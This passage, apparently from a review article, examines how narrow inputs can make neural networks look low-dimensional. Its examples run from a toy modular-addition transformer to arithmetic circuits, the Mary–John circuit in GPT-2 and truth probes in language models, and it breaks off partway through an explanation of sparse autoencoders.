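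Each circle spans two dimensions, so the method needs ten. The 113 number tokens could span up to 112 dimensions once their mean is subtracted, and the network has room for all 112 because it represents each token with 128 numbers.

The figure of ten counts the directions the output depends on, so it differs from a participation ratio or a variance threshold. The token representations included a sixth circle that the later stages hardly used, so a count based on variance might have given 12. Nanda and colleagues checked the figure of ten by intervening on the MLP neurons. When they kept only the activity along the ten directions, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by half. When they removed only those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

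### Why only ten directions?

The network used ten of a possible 112 directions, so the number of inputs did not force it to be simple. Other networks trained on modular addition have used far more directions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks with a single MLP layer and no attention used about half as many frequencies (values of $k$) as there were numbers. For 113 numbers, that would be 56 circles, which would fill all 112 dimensions if each had its own two directions.

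The training method matters too. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks a network's connection weights unless they help to reduce its error. The memorised answers needed larger weights than the circles, so late in training, weight decay removed the memorised solution and the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network did not grok.

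The task still mattered because it had a compact solution. If the researchers had filled the addition table with random answers, a few circles could not have produced them. But the task's regularity only made a simple solution possible, and the network's design and training determined whether the network used one.

The number of frequencies can also mislead, because it depends on which waves are used to describe the network. Researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used every frequency, and concluded that the method was more complicated than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies are needed if the waves follow exponents instead of the numbers themselves. When the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3,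 for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Reordering the inputs by exponent does not change how many straight directions the representations span, so a PCA count would have avoided the mistake.

### A capped measurement or an unrepresentative network

Finding few dimensions in a network trained on a simple task can mislead for two separate reasons. The task's inputs may vary in too few ways for any network's activity to look high-dimensional. Or the network may really be simple, but larger networks may work differently.

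In the recurrent networks that responded to a single stimulus, the lack of varied input capped the measured dimensionality. A researcher could correct this by giving the same network more varied inputs, provided that its training had prepared it for them. In the modular addition network, the measured dimensionality was far below the cap, so the network really was simple. Testing whether that simplicity is representative requires examining a larger model, because this network had already received every possible pair of numbers.

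There are good reasons to expect a difference. The toy network learned one task from a complete and regular table, under strong weight decay. A language model picks up addition while learning to predict the next token in ordinary text, and it adds with the same components that it uses for everything else. Nanda and colleagues noted that larger models use more and larger circuits.

### Circles in language models

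Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in three language models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They examined sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represented a number $a$ approximately as a mixture of nine functions:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

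The first function places the numbers along a line, and the others wind them around circles, so together they form a kind of helix. The functions with a period of 10 depend on a number's last digit, and those with a period of 2 depend on whether it is odd or even. For whole numbers, the sine with a period of 2 is always zero, so the helix spans at most eight directions, whereas 100 numbers could have spanned up to 100. The helix has an intrinsic dimension of one, since the number alone locates any point on it.

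To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced its internal representation of that number with either the actual representation of the right number or an approximation of it, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the most effective layer, the actual representation raised the score by 8.34. The helix approximation raised it by 7.21, 86 per cent as much, and an approximation using the first nine PCA directions raised it by 6.13. The helix did less well on other problems. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the helix achieved only 66 per cent of the full effect and did worse than PCA, so the model's representation of numbers has structure that the helix leaves out.

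Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating around these circles, much as the toy network does. In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. About one per cent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80 per cent of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with periodic curves preserved roughly 75 per cent of that performance. The researchers could not isolate the proposed method's central step, which combines two helices into one. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

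### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account, in which a model combines many rough rules, or heuristics, instead of following a single algorithm. The study covered all four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. For example, when Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, one of its neurons responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to particular patterns of digits. Each rule raises the scores of many numbers, but most of the rules that apply raise the score of the correct answer.

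When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues tested this circuit by replacing all activity outside it with averages. The circuit preserved 96 per cent of the correct answer's score, measured relative to the highest-scoring token. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough for a good result.

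They matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one heuristic. When they silenced all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. This is strong evidence that the heuristics matter, but weaker evidence that there is no algorithm. The researchers chose the heuristics by looking at the neurons, and a neuron can match a heuristic while also being part of a more systematic method. For example, a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 4 follows a rule about remainders, but its response is also a wave with a period of 10. The two accounts therefore partly describe the same neurons.

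The studies differ more on how the skill develops. In the toy network, a general method replaced a memorised one. In Pythia, Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics built up gradually and already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest stage where it performed well.

### Does the model add months on a circle?

The closest test of the toy result uses problems that wrap around, such as finding the month six months after August. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does this rather than rotating halfway round a circle, even though language models represent the months as points on one.

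They established this by moving activity between prompts. When they took the part of the internal state at layer 18 that holds the result of 6 + 8 and inserted it into a question about months, the model typically answered "February". When they inserted the result of a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases and never gave a month. The model also distinguished 3 from 15, whereas a rotation around a circle of 12 months would have merged them because both correspond to March.

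The circle of months was present at the word "August", but it did not appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A researcher who had seen the circle and knew how the toy network worked could easily have inferred the wrong method.

Some of the toy network's parts did carry over:

| | Toy transformer | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Periods | 113 divided by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 |
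| Neurons | 433 of 512 mostly follow a single frequency | 28 in layer 18, in groups that each follow one period |
| Wrapping around | Part of the addition | A separate step afterwards |
| Use in other tasks | None, since it learned only one | Ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours |

The 28 neurons make up 0.2 per cent of the MLP at layer 18. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Silencing all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. These figures describe one step in one layer, with the rest of the model intact. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 into February.

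Studying the toy network was therefore a good way to learn which components the larger model uses, but not how it arranges them. Counting dimensions would not have revealed the difference, because the larger model's helix uses at most eight directions for 100 numbers, which is about as compact as the toy network's ten directions for 113.

The larger model's method also makes sense given its training. Ordinary sums are common in text and questions about months are rarer, so it can reuse a skill it already has, whereas the toy network had no other skill to reuse. Driscoll and colleagues found similar reuse in recurrent networks trained on many tasks. This is a reason to expect any network trained on a single task to be unrepresentative in this respect.

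### Sums, stories and code

Most of this evidence comes from short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) repeated the search for heuristic neurons in three Llama 3 models, with the same problems written as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and declined as the comparison widened to less important ones.

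Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. They infer that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from the state it is in. A shared circuit is plausible, but the transfer is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the copied activity came from the later layers, where a simple linear readout can already recover the answer. The copied activity may therefore have supplied the answer itself, even if the model computes it differently in each format.

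The selection of problems may also make the models look tidier than they are. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues identified their neurons using only problems that the model answered correctly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark restricted their replacement tests in the same way. GPT-J gets about a fifth of its two-number sums wrong, so those tests leave out a substantial part of its behaviour. Feucht and colleagues did examine some failures, and found that when Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about months incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, it had still computed the right sum in 63 per cent of their tests. In those cases, the error came from converting the sum back to a month, a step that the toy network never needed.

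## Can a narrow set of prompts make a language model look simpler than it is?

The language models in the arithmetic studies were large, but their inputs were mostly short sums in a fixed format. Researchers often choose a set of prompts (input texts) that differ in only a few words, then look for the parts of the model that respond to the differences. The choice of prompts can limit what they find, much as using eight reach directions limits what an experimenter can find in motor cortex. For dimensionality, the limit follows from simple counting and holds for any model.

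### How many dimensions can a template produce?

Suppose a researcher runs $n$ prompts through a model and keeps one activation vector from each, such as the one at the last token in a particular layer. Like the average responses to separate odours, these $n$ points span at most $n-1$ dimensions once PCA has subtracted the mean. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, but a researcher who uses 100 prompts can find at most 99 dimensions.

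If the prompts come from a template, the limit may be much lower. Take sentences such as "Anna bought a lamp on Monday", with ten names, ten objects and four days. There are 400 combinations. If each slot has its own separate effect on the activation, the vector for name $i$, object $j$ and day $k$ is

$$x_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_k$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all the prompts. The ten name vectors $a_i$ must then sum to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions. The objects add another nine and the days three, which gives 21.

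The limit rises if the effect of one slot depends on what fills the others. Interactions between pairs of slots allow a further 9 × 9 + 9 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 135 dimensions, and interactions among all three allow 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 more, bringing the total to 399, one less than the number of prompts. The same 400 prompts therefore allow 21 dimensions or 399, depending on how the model combines the words. The model's width matters only if it is smaller than these numbers. Similarly, in Rigotti's monkeys, separate effects would have allowed seven dimensions, while mixed selectivity allowed 24.

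Keeping a vector from every token gives more points, but some of them are duplicates. In most language models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it, so each token before the first slot has the same vector in all 400 prompts.

This limit is only analogous to neural task complexity (NTC), because NTC relies on correlation lengths, and the names in a slot have no natural order or spacing along which to measure one. The closest match is the experiment with separate odours. In both cases, one can conclude little from a low count without knowing the maximum that the inputs allowed. Fifteen dimensions would be close to the maximum if the slots were additive, but a small fraction of the maximum if they interacted.

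Researchers who study language models more often ask what a component responds to, or which components produce an answer. A narrow prompt set can mislead them too, because comparing prompts reveals nothing about what the prompts share.

### One neuron with several meanings

An early warning that a narrow set of prompts can mislead came from a study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether single neurons in the model's final layer stood for recognisable concepts. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model and looked at the ten that activated a neuron most strongly. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, it responded to sentences that began with a date, and among sentences from novels,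 to characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

To check that this was not a fluke, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and others held random sentences, but the annotators didn't know which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they changed with the source of the text. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Sets based on random directions in the activation space, rather than on neurons, also showed patterns in 27 of 33 cases, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

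Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two features of BERT's activation space. Sentences from different sources occupy different regions, and similar sentences lie close together. Similarly, the northernmost houses in one town are neighbours and probably look alike, but they may not resemble the northernmost houses in another town.

Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the relationships found in one dataset did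 not hold in all four.

The experiment is about meaning rather than the number of dimensions, and it used one vector per sentence from an old model. The recommendation to test interpretations on several datasets still applies to newer tools, including sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

### The circuit for Mary and John

Many researchers have since moved from single neurons to circuits, subsets of a model's components said to carry out one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known example in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names,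 places and objects, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

They found a circuit of 26 heads, in seven classes, that appeared to follow a simple rule: find the names, discard any that occur twice and output the remaining one. Three of the classes carry out the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to steer attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The other classes support these steps, act as backups or make the correct answer less likely.

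To find the heads, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity along one path at a time with activity from a sentence that had three unrelated names, and measured how much this reduced the gap between the scores for Mary and John. They then tested the whole circuit by replacing the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The circuit alone preserved 87 per cent of the original gap.

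The averages preserve everything those sentences share, including the information that someone is giving something to someone, so that a name should follow "to". The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but much of the grammar comes from the averages. The researchers also left the MLP layers running, and the model could not do the task when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first.

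### What happens when Mary appears twice?

The rule predicts errors when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John didn't raise the error rate. Wang and colleagues found this weakness by using their knowledge of the circuit, but the rule doesn't explain why the model still got most of the sentences right.

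In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied this with 200 prompts for each of three formats. The table gives the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names.

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit for this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
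| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the full model on the new formats, although its supposed rule should have failed. Nainani and colleagues found that the knockout procedure caused this. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a path through the duplicate token heads to the output. Knocking out the other paths removes the signal that "Mary" is also a duplicate, so the circuit always suppresses "John". The full model receives both signals, so its output is less certain.

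They then searched for new circuits with the same methods, and all 26 heads reappeared. The circuit for two mentions of Mary added 10 connections to the original 110, and the circuit for three mentions added 20. Nainani and colleagues call this strong generalisation, which is a fair description of the circuit's parts. The original rule does not generalise in the same way, because it gives no way to choose between two duplicated names. They found one head that favours whichever name came first, but left most of that choice unexplained.

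The original prompts had therefore revealed nearly all the relevant heads but made their task look simpler than it is. When a prompt has only one duplicated name, an experimenter cannot tell whether the circuit suppresses any duplicate or weighs several duplicates against each other.

### The same heads with different signals

A more recent paper, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), traced a separate circuit for every prompt, identifying which heads influence one another and which directions in activation space carry the influence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, according to whether Mary or John came first in the opening clause. In another small model, Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller groups that followed the wording of the sentence.

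One of GPT-2's name mover heads appeared in both groups but received very different input. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover responded to that signal. When the right name came first, this method could not work, and the head relied on more general signals about repetition and sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but Franco and colleagues measured the difference between the signals directly.

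A list of attention heads would not show this difference, just as a list of active neurons would not show a change in how they fire together. The difference also helps reconcile these results with those of Nainani and colleagues, who mainly compared heads and connections.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how well circuits transfer between versions of a task. They found a circuit for each of seven versions of the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the 5 per cent of connections that mattered most. They then tested circuits on related versions and counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the target version's own circuit by more than sampling error would explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 3 of 21 pairs of versions, in one direction for 14 and in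 neither for 4.

Replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y" caused failures in both directions in every model. The table shows how much of the full model's behaviour each circuit preserved.

| | Letters: own circuit | Letters: names circuit | Names: own circuit | Names: letters circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 83% | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 78% | 90% | 79% |
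| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 76% | 93% | 66% |

These failures are partial, since the transferred circuits still preserved more than half of the behaviour. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because a circuit for a harder version may contain everything needed for an easier one. In that case, the easier prompts reveal only part of a larger mechanism. Across the four tasks that Rai and colleagues studied, 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways, 86 one way and 7 neither way. In one task, continuing a repeated sequence, every pair transferred both ways.

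A broader prompt set does not necessarily solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from the Mary and John task with prompts that required GPT-2 small to continue a sequence. The circuit for sequences alone scored −0.47 on the names task, on a scale where the full model scores 1. But the mixed prompts yielded a single circuit that scored 0.63 on both tasks. Most of its connections came from one or the other of the circuits found for each task separately. Averaging over varied prompts had merged two mechanisms into one, and the standard test did not detect this.

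### How much does the wording matter?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, go further and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in countless ways. They found circuits for individual prompts in three tasks, and these circuits grouped by template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small (choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun), the circuits for two groups of templates shared almost no connections. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in models trained with fewer nonzero weights, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so this training did not clearly help.

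Other results suggest that wording often matters less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that rate text, compares the effect of rewording with ordinary sampling error. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after rewording the instructions for one rating task shared about 75 per cent of their connections, while circuits found from two halves of the original data overlapped by only 65 to 70 per cent. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also found that paraphrasing prompts changed circuits less than resampling the data did. Low overlap between two circuits may therefore reflect an unstable search method, so a claim that the model has changed its mechanism needs evidence that the overlap is lower than resampling alone would produce.

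*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement that worked across several templates, in natural sentences and with 36 new pairs of verbs, but failed when an adverb followed a distracting noun. The researchers also copied the circuit's activity from one template to another. Activity from the more complicated templates worked well in the simplest one, but copying in the other direction worked less well. The simplest sentences seem to have used only part of what the circuit can do, as one would expect if simple inputs hide complexity.

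Paraphrases that keep a sentence's structure are probably a weak test. The larger changes came from reordering the names, replacing them with letters or adding a distraction, all of which can alter the information the model has to use. Pythia-160M is an exception because its circuits varied with smaller differences in wording.

### True statements, false statements and negations

Research on truth in language models is the closest parallel to adding dimensions to a neuroscience experiment. Researchers give a model true and false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and record its activations. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each activation by its position along one direction. If true statements score high and false ones low, they call that direction a truth direction. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), Marks and Tegmark reported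 in 2023 that such directions exist and transfer across datasets, including to negated statements.

Finding a single truth direction is partly a result of the experimental design. With only two groups of statements, true and false, the difference between their average activations is always a single vector. That vector could still fail to separate individual statements, so a probe's success is informative, but it doesn't show that truth has only one direction. Adding negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Japan", gives four groups, whose averages can span three dimensions.

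Bürger and colleagues argued in 2024 that negations do call for a second direction. For statements on one topic, their account is roughly

$$x \approx \mu + \tau g + \tau p h$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $g$ represents truth in general, and $h$ represents a truth signal that reverses under negation. For plain statements, true and false averages differ by $2(g+h)$, so the two directions look like one. For negated statements, they differ by $2(g-h)$.

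If $g$ and $h$ are at right angles, a probe trained on plain statements points along $g+h$. On negated statements, it separates true from false by an amount proportional to

$$(g+h)\cdot(g-h) = \lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert h\rVert^2$$

The probe works if the general signal is stronger and gives reversed answers if the other signal is stronger.

Later results show both outcomes within a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain statements at every layer and measured their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that is always backwards. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they worked well in the middle layers. On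 Bürger and colleagues' account, the general truth signal would have become stronger than the one that reverses under negation between the early and middle layers. A researcher who tested only plain statements would have seen no difference between those layers.

Changing "larger than" to "smaller than" can reverse a probe, as negation can. *How High Is 0.6?* compares published probes with a classifier that uses only the words of a statement. When trained on claims that one number is larger than another, this classifier got every "smaller than" claim wrong, probably because the same pair of numbers makes one claim true and the other false. A probe on the activations of Llama-2-13B was right only 7 per cent of the time, so it had probably learned something closer to the order of the numbers than to truth. In Llama-2-70B, the figure was 55 per cent, about chance. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*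 (2025) proposes that failures across negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe, and the difference between the two Llama models would fit that view.

### Do truth directions transfer between tasks?

Negation is a small change compared with moving from simple facts to exam questions or deliberate lies. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on seven datasets and found that the probes' directions were mostly at right angles to one another. Probes trained on one task worked poorly on others, and training on a mixture of tasks did not fix the problem. Combining the directions for other tasks also failed to reproduce the best direction for a given task.

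*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar failure. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.18 and 0.47 on a fourth, HaluEval. A new probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, so the model contained the information, but along a direction almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA one.

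Probes trained on one task sometimes work on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well to one another. Probes trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to these five types. Probes trained on cases where the model was expected to lie did worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

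The studies disagree about whether broader training helps. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that a probe trained on all of the paper's data types worked well on every one, and concludes that general truth directions exist. *The Confidence Manifold* found large gains from joint training in instruction-tuned models, including 31 and 28 percentage points on two datasets for Qwen2-7B, but gains of at most about 5 points in GPT-2 models. Differences in models and datasets may explain part of the conflict with the 2025 study.

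Finding one direction that separates true from false statements in every training task does not show that the model uses a common signal for truth. Suppose seven tasks each have their own truth direction, all at right angles to one another, and statements from one task hardly vary along the directions for the others. The sum of the seven directions will then separate true from false in every task, even though the tasks share no truth direction. Success on a task left out of training is better evidence of a common signal, because a sum of unrelated directions would fail there.

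Transfer remains difficult in the newest work. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier probes as sensitive to paraphrases and even typing errors. Instead of broadening the training, it tries to remove features of the answers that happen to correlate with correctness in a single dataset. If this improves transfer, some of the failures came from accidental patterns in the training data, and there may be fewer truth directions than the failures suggest.

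### Is it enough to state the scope?

Researchers who study circuits can reasonably reply that they claim only to explain a model's behaviour on the inputs they describe, and they can test that claim by intervening. If knocking out everything except 26 heads in GPT-2 small leaves 87 per cent of the behaviour intact on certain sentences, that result holds for those sentences even if the model does something else with others. Neuroscientists who observe a few dimensions in a recording without intervening have no comparable evidence that the animal needs only those dimensions.

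A narrow set of prompts is sufficient when the claim covers only the tested inputs. The network that learned modular addition is the easiest case, because the researchers could examine every possible input. Wang and colleagues limit their claim too, describing attention to a second "Mary" as "beyond the analysis" of their circuit. What Nainani and colleagues found about sentences with a second "Mary" doesn't refute a claim about the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used.

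But the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* offers an explanation of how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, without restricting it to those templates. A reader would naturally take this to include sentences that mention Mary twice, most of which the model completes correctly. According to the introduction, understanding mechanisms also helps to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Interventions on the original prompts cannot establish this claim about transfer. The paper's experiment with repeated names is a better test. Knowing the circuit helped predict that the model would make more mistakes, but not how it would still get most answers right.

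Even with a narrow set of prompts, interventions can reveal that a behaviour is less simple than it looks. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the score gap fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Some removals produced a difference as large as 87 per cent of the original gap, so the circuit was incomplete even for the sentences it was meant to explain.

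The interventions need interpretation too. *Position* (2026), an argument about causal claims in interpretability, criticises the 2022 study for not stating the assumptions behind its circuit. It also cites work by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that changing activity along a chosen direction can alter a model's output even if the model does not normally rely on that direction, an effect they call an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition would also rule out good explanations, and that the examples came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) asks researchers to specify their variables, their interventions and the other explanations that would fit the same evidence. The choice of average in a knockout belongs on that list, since it determines how much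 information the circuit still receives from the knocked-out components.

A stated scope is of little use for controlling or monitoring a model in ordinary use, where people write prompts that match no template. A lie detector has to work on lies unlike those in its training data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher show how control can go wrong. They took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence, applied it to another and made the model favour singular verbs. They recommend testing any claim about a task's circuit on new templates, which few studies yet do routinely.

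## Does studying language models on broad text reveal more structure?

Researchers can run a language model on ordinary text, such as novels, web pages and encyclopaedia articles, instead of adding templates one at a time. The activations from 10,000 unrelated passages could span all 4,096 dimensions of a model like Llama-3-8B, so the number of prompts no longer limits how many linear dimensions researchers can find. Any low dimensionality that remains must come from the text, the model or the method of measurement.

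### Intrinsic dimension, layer by layer

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of activity in OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each model has 32 layers and represents a token with 4,096 numbers. The researchers took 50,000 passages of 20 words, counting punctuation marks as words, from each of three collections: Bookcorpus (novels), Wikitext (Wikipedia text) and the Pile (web pages, code, books and research papers). They kept the activation at the last token, the only one that can contain information about the whole passage.

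Their estimator compares each point's distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour with its distance to the $2k$th. In $d$ dimensions, doubling the number of neighbours increases the distance by a factor of about

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

The ratio is 1.41 on a two-dimensional surface but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions. Cheng and colleagues chose values of $k$ at which the estimate was stable, usually around 32.

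In all five models, the intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below 4,096. It rose to a peak and then fell across the layers. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak appeared near the last layer.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations to find out what the layers at the main peak represent. Around the peak, the classifiers became worse at detecting a sentence's length or whether it contained a particular word, but they came close to their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and words that made no sense in context. The extra dimensions therefore appear in the layers where information about grammar and meaning becomes easy to read, although nobody removed those dimensions to see whether the model needed them.

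Later work has found similar values with a related estimator that uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applied it to 50,000 Wikitext passages of 100 words and again found a peak in the middle layers of every model, with a second, later peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak intrinsic dimensions of about 19 to 22 in six smaller models, even though their layers had 768 to 2,048 dimensions.

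### When the words are shuffled

Cheng and colleagues also shuffled the words of each collection before cutting it into passages, which preserved word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning. On the shuffled text, the intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak was also missing when untrained models processed normal text, and it grew during training in Pythia, so it seems to depend on what a model has learned about language.

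Shuffled text produced fewer dimensions than ordinary text, even though it is more varied in one sense, because almost any word can follow any other. In monkey visual cortex, by contrast, white noise produced more dimensions than natural scenes did. This is probably because visual neurons respond to small patterns of light and dark, which are abundant in noise, whereas the middle layers of a language model respond to relationships between words. More varied inputs raise dimensionality only if they vary in ways that the network distinguishes.

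Restricting the text had a milder effect. All five models had a lower intrinsic dimension on the novels than on the other two collections, but the peak remained. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the novels, all in lower case, were less like the models' training data. The novels' narrower range of subjects and styles could also have contributed.

### Are a few dozen dimensions too few?

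These estimates are probably too low, because geometric methods need close neighbours and each estimate used only 10,000 passages. Altan and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for one such method, by which 10,000 points are enough for about eight dimensions. Cheng and colleagues found that halving or doubling $k$ barely changed their results, but in 20 dimensions the 128th neighbour is only about 11 per cent farther away than the 16th, so this check covers a narrow range of distances. Comparing ordinary with shuffled text is safer, since both estimates used the same number of passages.

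The same doubt applies to the agreement between the six smaller models. Their peaks might coincide because language has about 20 local dimensions at that scale, or because the estimator cannot return much higher values from the available points.

Linear measures can give different results. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) summarises work by Lee and colleagues in which intrinsic dimension tracked how the meanings of words combine, while linear dimensionality tracked more superficial properties of the input. The paper also describes a problem that neuroscientists do not face. In many networks, one can multiply a unit's activity by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's outputs. That unit then contributes a hundred times as much variance, so the number of dimensions counted with PCA may change even though the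 computation has not.

A low intrinsic dimension is also compatible with a very large number of concepts. Suppose every activation is a mixture of 20 directions chosen from a million. Small changes to an activation can only change the amounts of its 20 directions, so the intrinsic dimension is 20. A passage about cooking and one about tax law would use different sets of 20, and over enough passages the activations could span every direction the model has.

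### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the directions that represent a model's features, on the assumption that the model represents more features than it has units. This arrangement, called superposition, is possible if the directions are not all at right angles and only a few features are active at once. PCA could not separate the features, because it never returns more directions than there are units.

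The researcher first runs the model on a large amount of text and records the activation $x$ for each token in one layer. The autoencoder scores $x$ against each of $n$ learned patterns, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero:

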